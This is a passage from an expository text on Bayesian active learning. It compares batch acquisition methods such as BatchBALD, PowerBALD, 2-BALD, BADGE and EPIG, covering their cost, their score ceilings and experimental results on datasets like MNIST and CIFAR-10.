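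Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) timed BatchBALD in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, which proposes methods that need much less computation. With a pool of 10,000 images in ten classes and 20 dropout samples, BatchBALD took 566 seconds to choose ten images and more than eight hours to choose 500, while picking the top BALD scores took 0.2 seconds in both cases. They note that BatchBALD rarely works for batches of more than about five to ten. *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* gives seven as a common maximum, because drawing random label combinations "does not work well in practice".

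### The ceiling on the score

Even with unlimited computing time for the label combinations, a small number of posterior samples limits how large a batch BatchBALD can assess. Because mutual information is symmetric, we can also write the score as the reduction in uncertainty about which sample is right:

$$\mathrm I[y_1,\dots,y_b;\theta]=\mathrm H[\theta]-\mathbb E_{y_1,\dots,y_b}\big[\mathrm H[\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_b]\big]\le\mathrm H[\theta].$$

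The inequality holds because the remaining entropy cannot be negative. If $\theta$ can only be one of $T$ equally weighted samples, its entropy is $\log_2T$ bits, so no batch can score more than that, however large. The limit is 2 bits for four samples, 3.3 for ten and 6.6 for 100.

The same ceiling applies to the BALD score of a single image, but it matters far more for a batch. We can see this by adding to B and D a third example, E, with probabilities 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99. E has a BALD score of 0.92 bits and doesn't overlap with either B or D on its own. But B and D already score 1.84 bits together, so no example can add more than 0.16, and E adds only 0.11. This would be right if the four samples were the only plausible models. If they stand in for thousands of plausible models, E's label could be almost as informative as B's or D's, and the gain is low because there are too few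 samples.

As a batch grows, the score saturates, so every remaining candidate has a gain close to zero and small estimation errors can decide which one ranks first. Ten binary labels that each provide 0.92 bits with no overlap total 9.2 bits, and the estimate needs nearly 600 posterior samples to reach that total. With a deep ensemble of five networks, only the first few choices can be meaningful.

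Errors in the estimated gains also weaken the 63% guarantee. Krause and Guestrin show that if every gain is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed score falls by up to $2b\varepsilon$. Errors of 0.05 bits in a batch of ten could therefore lower it by a whole bit, which is a lot when the maximum is 3.3. This is a worst case, and their experiments suggested that good results need far fewer random draws than the theory requires. The estimates can still be clearly wrong. BoTorch, a software library whose version of BatchBALD works with Gaussian processes, warns users when an estimated information gain is negative, which is impossible for the true value.

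### The experiments

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal compared BatchBALD with picking the points with the highest BALD scores on four image datasets. They used MC dropout, retrained the model from new random weights in every round and reported the median of six runs. The table shows how many labels each rule needed to reach a given accuracy with batches of ten.

| Dataset | Dropout samples | Accuracy | BatchBALD | BALD |
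|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated MNIST | 10 | 90% | 100 | 280 |
| MNIST | 100 | 90% | 90 | 120 |
| MNIST | 100 | 95% | 200 | 250 |
| CINIC-10 | 50 | 59% | 1,170 | 1,330 |

Repeated MNIST, a deliberate worst case, contains three versions of every training image, each with slightly different random noise. BALD did worse than random choice on it, and variation ratios, the best rule in the 2017 MNIST study, only matched random choice. The clearest evidence that redundancy caused BALD's poor result comes from changing the number of copies. BatchBALD needed 100 labels regardless of the number of copies, while BALD needed 120 with no extra copies, 160 with one extra copy of each image, 280 with two and 300 with four.

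On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD needed 50 fewer labels than BALD to reach 95% accuracy, a 20% reduction. The middle half of its runs needed between 190 and 230 labels, while BALD's middle half started at 250, so the difference is probably real despite the small number of runs. But changes to the network and training procedure since the 2017 study had saved more labels than BatchBALD did, reducing the number BALD needed by 85 from 335.

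BALD got much worse as the batch grew from one image to 40. BatchBALD did equally well with batches of five and ten, and only slightly worse with 40. The researchers suggest that noise in the estimates caused the small decline. Saturation may also have contributed, since with 100 samples the score for a batch of 40 can't exceed 6.6 bits, or 0.17 per image.

On MNIST, BatchBALD with batches of ten nearly matched the results of BALD with retraining after every label, and it took much less time. Choosing all ten points before seeing any of their labels therefore did little harm. BatchBALD took only slightly longer in total to reach 95% accuracy than BALD with batches of ten. Its selection was slower, but it needed fewer rounds.

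The third dataset, EMNIST, adds handwritten letters to the digits, for 47 classes. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal chose five images per batch, used ten dropout samples, and let an untrained network choose the first batch instead of starting from labelled images. BatchBALD beat both random choice and BALD, and BALD did not beat random choice. BatchBALD also spread its choices more evenly over the classes, while BALD neglected some of them. These results are impressive given that ten samples cap every score at 3.3 bits, although disagreement over 47 classes could reach 5.6 bits. The cap also affects BALD, so more samples might have helped both rules.

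CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken photographs from ImageNet, and its pool had 160,000 images. The researchers fine-tuned VGG16, which had already been trained on ImageNet. BatchBALD pulled ahead of BALD after about 500 labels and reached 59% accuracy with 12% fewer labels. This test has the smallest gain in the table. It is also the most realistic of the four, but the researchers used 20,000 labelled validation images to decide when to stop training, far more than the roughly 1,200 images the rules chose for labelling. Both rules had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but a real project could not count on the same accuracy.

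In the comparison, the researchers fixed the dropout patterns for BatchBALD but gave BALD the advantage of varying patterns, because the added noise usually improves its batches. Random errors in the scores break up groups of similar images that would otherwise all rank at the top. Janz and colleagues had earlier used the same effect in work on molecules, taking few dropout samples to get more varied batches.

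Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal expect BatchBALD to work when some classes are rare in the pool, provided the test set is balanced. They warn against using either BALD or BatchBALD when the test set is unbalanced, because both rules select images for learning about every class, regardless of how common it is. BatchBALD uses only the model's predictions for the unlabelled images, although training on those images as well might give better uncertainty estimates. For larger batches, they say the main obstacle is noise from MC dropout's rough approximation of the posterior and from the random label combinations.

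## Selecting large batches at lower cost

A labelling round often includes hundreds or thousands of examples. BatchBALD took more than eight hours to choose 500 images. A project might accept that wait for a good batch, but BatchBALD's score soon saturates, and Kirsch and Gal (2021) observe in *PowerEvaluationBALD* that the method picks the later images of a batch essentially at random.

### Drawing the batch at random, weighted by score

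If chance decides most of a large batch anyway, we may as well use it on purpose and save the eight hours. Kirsch and Gal draw the batch at random without replacement, and give pool example $i$, with BALD score $s_i$, the probability

$$p_i=\frac{s_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j s_j^{\beta}}.$$

They call this PowerBALD. With $\beta=0$ it is random choice, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches picking the highest scores.

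Example B and its copy B′ both score 0.92 bits, and the less extreme version of D scores 0.86. Picking the top two always gives B and B′. If these three were the whole pool, PowerBALD would pick that pair 35% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 49% with $\beta=8$.

A low $\beta$ therefore gives more varied batches, but it can waste labels on low-scoring images. Suppose 100 images in a pool of 10,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01. With $\beta=1$, the first draw picks a low-scoring image 52% of the time because there are so many of them. With $\beta=8$, this practically never happens.

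In code, PowerBALD adds one line to ordinary BALD:

1. Compute the BALD score $s_i$ of every pool example.
2. Draw a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each, and compute $\log s_i-\frac1\beta\log(-\log u_i)$.
3. Take the examples with the highest results.

The added term is known as Gumbel noise. To see why it gives the right probabilities, we can write the result of step 2 as $-\frac1\beta\log t_i$, where $t_i=-\log(u_i)/s_i^\beta$. The highest results have the smallest $t_i$. Each $t_i$ behaves like the waiting time until a clock rings, if clock $i$ rings at an average rate of $s_i^\beta$. The chance that clock $i$ rings first is its share of the total rate, which is $p_i$. How much longer a clock takes to ring doesn't depend on how long it has already run, so after each ring, the chance that a remaining clock rings next is its share of the remaining total rate, as drawing without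 replacement requires.

Kirsch and colleagues justify the noise by showing how quickly BALD scores become outdated. They trained a digit classifier on 20 labeled images, then used BALD to add one image at a time and tracked how the ranking changed. After about 50 new labels, the images that had started in the top 1% had ranks that were negatively correlated with their original ones. Many of the images that had been most informative were now among the least informative, because the model had already learned from similar images.

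A second test kept choosing images from an old ranking instead of rescoring them after each label. When the scores were frozen at 20 labels, with the model at 73% accuracy, the old ranking kept up with one-at-a-time BALD until about 40 labels and then fell behind. When they were frozen at 120 labels and 93% accuracy, the next 50 choices did as well as choices made with updated scores. This was a single run on MNIST, but it suggests using small batches early and larger ones later.

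Gumbel noise is a crude model of how scores change as examples are chosen. Copies of a chosen example lose their value while unrelated examples keep theirs, but the noise affects both alike. If a pool has 99 copies of B and one D, all with the same score, a PowerBALD batch of two contains D only 2% of the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. After picking a copy of B, BatchBALD would pick D.

The first tests did not expose this weakness. Kirsch and Gal used a version of MNIST with every image repeated twice, and found that PowerBALD with 20 dropout samples beat BatchBALD with 100. With four repetitions, Kirsch and colleagues found PowerBALD almost level with BatchBALD at $\beta=1$ and ahead of it at $\beta=8$, a value they had tuned. But in both datasets every image has the same number of copies, which suits random sampling. A pool in which one scene appears thousands of times and others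 only once would be a harder test.

MIO-TCD comes closer to that, with 500,000 traffic-camera images that include duplicates, rare classes and uninformative pictures. With batches of 100, PowerBALD did slightly better than picking the images with the top BALD scores and much better than random choice. Because its lead over top-score selection was small and came from only three runs, this is weaker evidence than the MNIST results that adding noise helps.

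### Subtracting the overlap pair by pair

Another option is to keep the joint score but calculate it roughly. BatchBALD is the sum of the BALD scores minus the total correlation of the labels, and the costly part is the total correlation, which involves every label in the batch at once. Kirsch (2023), in *Speeding Up BatchBALD*, replaces it with the overlap between pairs:

$$\sum_i\mathrm I[y_i;\theta]-\sum_{i<j}\mathrm I[y_i;y_j].$$

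He calls this 2-BALD. To count the people in several overlapping clubs, one can add up the members of each club, subtract those shared by each pair of clubs, add back those shared by each group of three, and so on. 2-BALD uses the same principle but stops after the pairs.

The greedy search starts from the ordinary BALD scores. Each time it adds an example to the batch, it computes the mutual information between that example's label and each remaining candidate's label, and subtracts it from that candidate's score. With $C$ classes, a pair of labels has only $C^2$ combinations, so they don't need to be sampled. On MNIST, 2-BALD took 2 minutes to choose ten images and BatchBALD took 30 minutes. Accuracy was about the same, although BatchBALD had the advantage of using batches of five in that comparison.

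*Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* independently introduced the same idea under the name Large BatchBALD. With an ensemble of five networks and a pool of nearly 50,000 digits, Large BatchBALD took 18 seconds to choose ten images and 20 seconds to choose twenty, compared with 269 and 839 seconds for BatchBALD. The paper's printed formula subtracts each pair's overlap twice. For B and B′, this gives 0.12 bits instead of the exact joint score of 0.98 bits, which results from subtracting the overlap once.

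Even with each pair counted once, the approximation breaks down as the batch grows. Three copies of B provide 1.00 bits, but 2-BALD scores them at 0.18. It scores four copies at −1.48, although mutual information can't be negative. The greedy search would avoid such copies, but many small overlaps add up in the same way. An image worth 0.92 bits that shares 0.1 bits with each of ten chosen images gets a gain of −0.08, so it ranks below a useless image, which gets 0.

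Kirsch saw this happen on MNIST. In large batches, the images with the highest initial scores ended with the most negative scores, and 2-BALD did worse than random selection. He suggests also computing the version of the score with three-way terms and ending the batch when the two scores diverge, but he did not test this.

In experiments on eleven datasets, Large BatchBALD generally beat plain BALD. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, it beat both BALD and BatchBALD with batches of ten, but lost that advantage with batches of 50. Sampling examples with probability proportional to a power of their score improved both Large BatchBALD and BALD, and the two randomised versions did about equally well over all the datasets. Large BatchBALD's pairwise terms therefore seem to add little once sampling is random, although they helped on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and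 on a version of CIFAR-100 with repeated images.

### Using the spread of the predicted probabilities

BatchBALD is slow because it works with combinations of labels. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* avoids labels altogether and looks at how the predicted probabilities vary across posterior samples. For each class $c$, let $K_c$ be the matrix of covariances between the probabilities that the samples give to class $c$ for each pair of images in the batch. The score is

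$$\sum_c\log\det K_c.$$

A determinant is large when the images' probabilities vary a lot and independently of each other. For B and its copy B′, the covariance equals the variance, so the determinant is 0 and the score is minus infinity. B and the original D have a covariance of 0, which gives the largest determinant possible for those variances. The formula assumes that the probabilities follow a normal distribution and that the classes are independent. Both assumptions are false because the class probabilities of an image must add up to 1.

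A greedy search builds the batch, and the number of operations it needs grows with the square of the batch size. Choosing ten images from a pool of 60,000, with ten classes and 100 posterior samples, takes about 120 million basic operations, compared with six trillion for BatchBALD. Choosing 500 would take about 150 billion, still far fewer than BatchBALD needs for ten.

The number of posterior samples also limits this method, but less severely. With $T$ samples, $K_c$ loses full rank once the batch has $T$ or more images, so 100 samples can distinguish up to 99 images. With the same 100 samples, BatchBALD's ceiling of $\log_2T$ bits allows for only about seven clear yes-or-no labels. For larger batches, this method adjusts $K_c$ with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard technique that keeps the calculation stable but cannot add information about overlap that the samples lack.

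In a test on CIFAR-10 with a small network, the method was slightly more accurate than BatchBALD when choosing one image at a time, and faster and more accurate with batches of 10 and 50. The test had five runs and compared the method only with BatchBALD, so it is unclear whether the method would beat PowerBALD or even random choice.

### Diversity from features and gradients

Some rival methods use distances between examples to vary the batch, and need no posterior samples. The core-set method of Sener and Savarese represents each image by the network's internal features. It repeatedly picks the pool image that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among the images already labelled or chosen. This spreads the batch over the pool but ignores the model's uncertainty. Cao and Tsang (2021), in *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements*, point out that the method also tends to pick images at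 the edges of the data, which represent the rest poorly.

Cao and Tsang's own method, geometric BALD, tries to combine the two approaches. Before any training, it picks a first set of images much as the core-set method does, but rescales distances so that the search follows an ellipsoid instead of a sphere and stays away from the edges. Once a model exists, it ranks the pool by uncertainty and keeps the high-ranking images that best represent the others. They report that it beat BALD and BatchBALD and worked well with noisy and repeated images. Its clearest advantage is at the start, when there are no labels and BALD has little information to use.

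*Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces BADGE. For each image, BADGE treats the model's top prediction as the correct label and computes how training on that label would change the final layer. This gradient is a vector that is long when the model is unsure, and its direction depends on the image's features and predicted class. BADGE then picks images one at a time, favouring those whose vectors are far from the ones already chosen. The batch therefore tends to avoid images with confident predictions, because their vectors are short, and images similar to those already chosen, because their vectors are similar too.

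In timings by Kirsch and colleagues, BADGE took about seven minutes to choose 500 images from a pool of 10,000, while PowerBALD took 0.2 seconds. The two did almost equally well on MIO-TCD. PowerBALD did better on MNIST with four repetitions, even though BADGE used batches of 20, which suited it better than smaller batches.

### Imagining labels for the part already chosen

Choosing one example at a time works well because each new label updates the model. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, imitate this by making up the labels that have not arrived yet:

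1. Draw ten complete sets of imagined labels for the pool from the current Bayesian model, and make a copy of the model for each set.
2. Score every candidate with each copy and add the one with the highest average score to the batch.
3. Update each copy as if its imagined label for that example were real.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full, then discard the imagined labels and send the batch to annotators.

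If we applied this to the two coins in the drawer and scored tosses by BALD, a second toss would score 0.24 bits on average over the imagined first tosses, the same as with BatchBALD. Hu and Mussmann also tried a version that needs less computation, using a single set of labels, the most likely one for each example. For the first coin toss, that label would always be heads, so the second toss would get too high a score, 0.32 bits.

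The advantage over BatchBALD is that each update produces new posterior samples, whereas BatchBALD has to score the whole batch with samples drawn before the first choice. A batch of 20 unrelated yes-or-no labels has over a million equally likely combinations. Hu and Mussmann show that estimating the probabilities of these combinations can take a comparable number of samples. Their method never needs the joint probability of more than two labels.

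Selecting a batch of 20 with ten sets of labels requires 200 model updates, which is infeasible if each update means retraining a deep network. Hu and Mussmann instead keep the features of a pretrained network fixed and fit only a Bayesian logistic regression on top, with 400 posterior samples. They also replace BALD with EPIG, which scores a candidate by how much knowing its label should reduce uncertainty about the labels of other inputs.

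They tested eleven datasets and ran each method ten times. For the text and image datasets, the task was to tell one class from all the others. The table shows the final accuracy, in per cent, after starting with 100 random labels and adding ten batches of ten:

| Rule | AG News | Yelp reviews | CIFAR-10 | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.6 | 75.4 | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| Top BALD scores | 77.0 | 69.6 | 79.4 | 81.8 |
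| BatchBALD | 78.7 | 70.8 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| PowerBALD ($\beta=1$) | 81.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 84.3 |
| Core-set | 73.2 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| BADGE | 79.4 | 75.2 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| Lowest confidence | 83.8 | 77.3 | 87.3 | 91.8 |
| Top EPIG scores | 84.2 | 77.1 | 84.7 | 90.4 |
| EPIG with imagined labels | 83.5 | 77.4 | 85.5 | 93.6 |

In these results, BatchBALD did better than selecting the examples with the highest BALD scores but worse than random choice on all four datasets, and PowerBALD was roughly level with random choice. Hu and Mussmann conclude that $\beta=1$ is not a safe default, because the right amount of noise depends on how similar the high-scoring examples are, which varies between datasets. But the amount of noise is probably not the main problem here, since BatchBALD handles overlap explicitly and still did badly.

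Taking the top EPIG scores without imagined labels already beat every BALD method in the table, so the imagined labels do not explain most of the improvement either. Their benefit was clearer across all the datasets and budgets, where final accuracy was on average 1.5 percentage points higher than with the top EPIG scores. Two of these used batches of 20, and at that size the method with imagined labels mostly matched EPIG with retraining after every label, while BatchBALD was too slow to finish a single round in the time allowed. Nobody has yet reported results for the same procedure with BALD scores, which would separate the effect of the batching from that of the score.

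Lowest confidence, also called variation ratios, takes almost no compute and does not account for diversity. It was still the best rule on CIFAR-10 and close to the best on both text datasets. With two classes, it ranks examples exactly as predictive entropy does, so subtracting the aleatoric term from predictive entropy made selection worse on the two-class tasks.

### When examples have different prices

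All of these methods treat every label as equally expensive. *ConBatch-BAL* studies building inspections in Rotterdam, where the cost of a label includes travel from the previous building. It gives two ways to spend a fixed budget on a batch. The greedy version repeatedly picks the highest-scoring building that the remaining budget covers, so it may spend nearly everything on one distant building. The thresholding version limits the cost of each label to the remaining budget divided by the number of buildings still to be chosen. With a budget of 100 for ten buildings, the first can cost at most 10. If it costs only 4, the limit for the second rises to 96/9, or about 10.7.

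When the budget limited travel distance, both versions reached the target accuracy in fewer rounds than random selection. Both can use the BatchBALD score, but then its limits on batch size also apply. BatchBALD's guarantee of reaching 63% of the best score no longer holds, because how much of the budget an example uses can depend on what is already in the batch.

### Choosing a method

BatchBALD has good results on MNIST for batches of up to about ten, with few classes and 100 or more posterior samples. With more classes, 2-BALD is easier to run. For example, with the 47 classes of EMNIST, a pair of labels has 2,209 possible combinations, while five labels have 229 million.

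PowerBALD is the sensible BALD method to start with for batches of dozens or hundreds with a deep network, because it takes no longer than picking the top scores and usually does better. Kirsch and Gal found that an exponent of around 5 worked well, and a value above 1 makes particular sense if most of the pool scores close to zero. The method based on predicted probabilities is worth trying if posterior samples are plentiful, as with MC dropout, but it is poorly suited to an ensemble of five networks.

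If only a final layer needs retraining and there are few classes, the results support using EPIG with imagined labels. The computation needed for its scoring grows with the square of the number of classes, so 100 classes take 2,500 times as much work as two. If the model can be retrained often, smaller batches are a simpler remedy than any of these methods, especially for the first hundred labels or so, when the scores become outdated fastest. Scoring by lowest confidence takes so little computation that a project can test it alongside whichever method it picks.

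## Choosing labels for the predictions that matter

Hu and Mussmann's best results came from replacing BALD with EPIG. BALD measures how much information a label provides about the model's parameters, while EPIG measures how much it provides about the predictions we want the model to make.

### Information that no prediction uses

The 2023 paper that introduced EPIG, *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, uses a Gaussian process to show that measurements can have a high BALD score but provide almost no information about the predictions we want. Suppose we want to predict a smooth curve between 0 and 1, and we measure it at 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Measurements this far apart are practically independent. With the paper's settings, each one provides half a bit, so their joint BALD score is 5 bits. But even at the closest points, 1 and 10, the curve's values have a correlation below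 $10^{-35}$, so the measurements provide essentially no information about the interval we care about. If we take $n$ measurements at $n, 2n,\dots,n^2$ and let $n$ grow, the BALD score goes to infinity while the information about the predictions we want goes to zero.

Large pools cause a milder version of this problem. In a test with two classes and two-dimensional inputs, most points lay near the centre and a few lay far out. A larger pool contains more of the far-out points, which BALD tends to pick, so BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew. With 100,000 points in the pool and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than random choice, while EPIG did well. The pool and the test points came from the same distribution, so a mismatch can't explain the failure.

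Removing unusual inputs before running BALD is not a reliable fix, because a rare input can share features with common ones, which makes its label useful.

### Expected predictive information gain

EPIG needs a distribution $p_*$ of target inputs, the inputs on which we want good predictions. If $x_*$ is a target input and $y_*$ its unknown label, the score of a candidate $x$ is

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb E_{x_*\sim p_*}\big[\mathrm I[y;y_*\mid x,x_*,\mathcal D]\big].$$

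This is the average amount by which learning the candidate's label should reduce the entropy of a target's label. To estimate it, we draw $M$ target inputs and use the same $T$ posterior samples as for BALD. For each target, we calculate a joint probability $\bar p(y,y_*)$ for every pair of labels as in BatchBALD, by multiplying the two probabilities within each sample and averaging the products. The score is

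$$\widehat{\mathrm{EPIG}}(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{y,\,y_*}\bar p(y,y_*^j)\log_2\frac{\bar p(y,y_*^j)}{\bar p(y)\,\bar p(y_*^j)}.$$

With $C$ classes, $T$ posterior samples and $M$ targets, BALD sums about $CT$ terms per candidate and EPIG about $C^2TM$. If $C = 10$ and $T = M = 100$, that is 1,000 terms for BALD and a million for EPIG.

Here is an example in which the two scores disagree. Suppose there are four posterior samples, and every input the model will receive in use is like G:

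| Input | Probability of a positive label | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate D | 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Candidate F | 0.80, 0.80, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Target G | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | | |

BALD scores D higher than F. But D's label only separates the first and third samples from the second and fourth. Each of those pairs contains one sample that predicts 0.95 for G and one that predicts 0.05, so the prediction for G stays at 0.5 whatever D's label is. F's label is noisier, but it does change the prediction for G. If F's label is positive, Bayes' rule changes the weights of the four samples from 0.25 each to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the prediction for G rises to 0.77.

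The ranking depends on the targets. If some targets instead had predictions of 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05, D's label would provide 0.68 bits of information about each of them. D would rank above F once these targets made up about a quarter of the total.

Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*, split the BALD score to show what EPIG leaves out:

$$\mathrm I[y;\theta]=\mathrm I[y;y_*]+\mathrm I[y;\theta\mid y_*].$$

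The first term is the information relevant to the target, and the second is the information we would still gain about the parameters if we already knew the target's label. The two terms are 0.22 and 0.06 for F, and 0 and 0.92 for D. EPIG is the average of the first term over the targets, so it can never exceed BALD.

### Pools with irrelevant or unbalanced classes

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* compared the two scores on three versions of MNIST:

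| Version | Pool | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | 4,000 of each digit | All ten digits equally |
| Unbalanced | 400 each of 0 to 4, and 4,000 each of 5 to 9 | All ten digits equally |
| Redundant | 4,000 of each digit | Only 1s and 7s |

On Redundant MNIST, annotators label any digit other than 1 or 7 "neither". If the full budget of 300 images were chosen at random, only about 60 would be a 1 or a 7. The network used MC dropout with 100 passes, and each selection rule had 20 runs. EPIG beat both BALD and random choice on all three versions of MNIST, and its lead over BALD was by far the largest on Redundant MNIST.

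In those runs, EPIG's target inputs matched the test images. EPIG did about as well with targets drawn from the pool instead, even on Redundant MNIST, where four-fifths of such targets are irrelevant digits. A rough idea of the target inputs may therefore be enough. Part of EPIG's advantage probably comes from avoiding images that are unlike most others, and any broad set of targets would let it do that.

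On three smaller datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and recorded vowels), EPIG clearly outperformed BALD in some cases and matched it in others.

Mussmann and colleagues used seven image collections to compare BALD with a rule that ranks candidates the same way as EPIG. They ran two experiments on each collection, one with starting labels from the same distribution as the test images and one with labels from a different distribution. Their rule beat BALD in four of the 14 experiments and tied in the other ten, and the gap was widest when the distributions differed. Switching from BALD to EPIG may therefore change little on an ordinary, well-matched pool.

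### Better representations from unlabelled data

EPIG uses the model to estimate which inputs are related, and a network trained on 20 labelled images does this poorly. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, propose learning the relationships from the unlabelled images first. They train an encoder without labels to turn each image into a list of features, then keep it fixed and use active learning only for a small classifier on top.

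They also show that networks trained only on labels can be bad at separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. After training on 10 MNIST images, deep ensembles and MC dropout classified much of their uncertainty as aleatoric. After training on 10,000 images, much of that supposedly irreducible uncertainty had disappeared.

The pretrained encoder greatly improved accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and dSprites (a set of simple drawn shapes). With these models, EPIG reliably beat random choice, but BALD did not. BALD clearly beat random choice in only two of the four combinations of encoder and classifier tested on MNIST. When the pool contained many irrelevant classes, both BALD and EPIG beat random choice by a large margin.

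The small classifier in most of these tests was a random forest, with each tree acting as a posterior sample. The paper notes that BALD is equivalent to maximum entropy for these forests, presumably because each fully grown tree assigns all its probability to one class, which makes the aleatoric term zero. This complicates the comparison with BALD, because its poor results with these forests are also poor results for maximum entropy.

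The ImageNet test avoided this problem because it used a small dropout network on top of the encoder. The task was to sort photographs into ten groups, such as birds and trucks, plus "other". Of the 1,000 equally common classes in the pool, 747 belonged to "other", but the test set contained few images from them. With 1,000 labels and 20 runs per rule, EPIG beat BALD, random choice and six other rules, including BADGE and the core-set method.

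Fixing the encoder also saves time. On CIFAR-10, one round of labelling with EPIG took 29 seconds instead of 42 minutes.

### Estimating the fall in loss directly

An older method starts from the test loss itself. Roy and McCallum, in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* (2001), choose the example whose label should leave the model with the lowest expected loss:

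1. For a candidate $x$ and a possible label $y$, add the pair to the training set and retrain the model.
2. Use the retrained model to estimate the average loss over the rest of the pool.
3. Repeat this for every possible label of $x$, and average the losses using the current model's probabilities for those labels.
4. After doing this for all candidates, request the label of the one with the lowest average.

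The true labels in step 2 are unknown, so the method uses the retrained model's own predictions instead. For log loss, the estimate is then the average entropy of those predictions. The method therefore favors labels that will make the model more confident and, like EPIG, can go wrong if the model is confidently mistaken.

Retraining is the main obstacle, because each choice takes one training run for every possible label of every candidate. Roy and McCallum used naive Bayes, a simple text classifier based on word counts, so adding a document changed only a few counts. They also considered only 250 random candidates at a time, and choosing a document typically took less than a second.

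On newsgroup posts about computer graphics and a windowing system, their method reached 77.2% accuracy after 16 labels, while a form of query by committee that favours typical documents needed 68. On a harder pair of newsgroups, the label counts were about 42 and 70. In the easier task, an average of 9.8 of the first ten documents their method chose were tutorials or lists of frequently asked questions, compared with 5.8 for query by committee. These choices make sense because such documents probably contain much of a newsgroup's typical vocabulary.

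A version based on zero-one loss did no better than random choice, and Roy and McCallum could not explain why. Mussmann and colleagues later found a similar weakness and attributed it to this loss responding only to inputs near the boundary between classes. If a label makes the model less sure of a wrong answer but doesn't change the answer, the loss stays the same.

Mussmann and colleagues removed the retraining by reweighting posterior samples, as we did for F. With log loss, their score is minus the sum of the targets' remaining entropies. The targets' entropies before labelling are the same for every candidate, so this score ranks candidates in the same order as EPIG. *When, Where, How* (2026) instead avoids retraining by using a pretrained model for tabular data that takes labelled examples as part of its input, so a possible label can be added to that input.

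### Expected scores for text and for unequal mistakes

*Diversity Enhanced Active Learning with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Tan, Du and Buntine, 2021) applied expected error reduction to text classification with modern networks. It replaced zero-one loss with losses that reward accurate probabilities, so that a better probability counts even if the predicted label stays the same. Its CoreLog version uses log loss and has the same form as EPIG. Its CoreMSE version uses squared error, which gives less weight to very unlikely labels.

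They trained five copies of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on different splits of the labelled texts. For each candidate text and each label it could have, they reweighted the five networks by Bayes' rule and measured how the predictions changed on a fixed sample of unlabelled texts. To choose a batch, they kept the highest-scoring candidates, grouped those that would change the same predictions, and took one text from each group.

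CoreMSE and CoreLog ranked above all the other rules tested on news articles, medical abstracts and two sets of film reviews, with each run starting from 26 labels. BALD did poorly in the tests that chose one text at a time. With 100,000 unlabelled articles, one round took 654 seconds with either new rule and 650 with BALD, presumably because running the networks takes much longer than the new rules' extra calculations. However, five networks approximate the posterior only very roughly, and each method had only five runs per dataset.

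Some mistakes matter more than others. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) derives a selection rule for each of a large family of losses, with BALD and EPIG as special cases. One new rule, a weighted EPIG, gives more weight to chosen classes. On three datasets with two high-priority classes each, it selected more examples from those classes and reduced the weighted loss.

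The choice of loss can matter a lot. In an artificial regression problem, Huang and colleagues compared a rule for ordinary squared error with a rule for an error that counts more where the true value is high:

| Rule | Ordinary error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Matched to ordinary error | 0.34 | 107 |
| Matched to weighted error | 1.59 | 72 |

The weighted rule was the best for its own purpose and worse than random choice for the other.

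### Scoring the effect on the whole pool

EPIG considers one target at a time and averages the results. Kirsch and Gal had earlier proposed a score for a whole set of evaluation inputs, which they call EvaluationBALD. It is the difference between two BALD scores, one from the current model and one from a model that has also trained on the evaluation set:

$$\mathrm I[y;\theta\mid x,\mathcal D]-\mathrm I[y;\theta\mid x,\mathcal D\cup\mathcal D_{\text{eval}}].$$

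An odd image stays uncertain even after the second model has trained on everything else, so the two terms nearly cancel. An image that resembles many others gets a high score. The evaluation labels are unknown, so Kirsch and Gal use the pool as the evaluation set and train the second model on the first one's predictions. They suggest that negative scores could identify examples that hinder training. But if labels are independent given the parameters, the argument by Mussmann and colleagues rules out negative values, so a negative score would be an artefact of the approximation. On MNIST with repeated images, the batch version of EvaluationBALD beat BatchBALD.

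*Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology* also scores each candidate by its effect on the whole pool, but measures uncertainty with the Vendi entropy. For each candidate, the method tries the three most likely labels in turn, retrains a dropout network on each, and draws 100 complete lists of labels for the pool. Two lists are similar if they agree on most images. The Vendi entropy is calculated from the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between lists. It is zero if all the lists are the same and highest if no two agree on anything. The method picks the candidate expected to lower this entropy most.

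On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, this method reached 88% accuracy with 500 labels, about 12 percentage points more than the best of BALD, BatchBALD and two other rules. It needed 150 labels to reach 75%. The comparison did not include EPIG or random choice, so it is unclear whether the Vendi entropy itself helped or whether any score based on the pool's predictions would have done as well. Scoring each candidate took about 4 seconds, so scoring 5,000 one after another would take more than five hours.

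### When BALD remains reasonable

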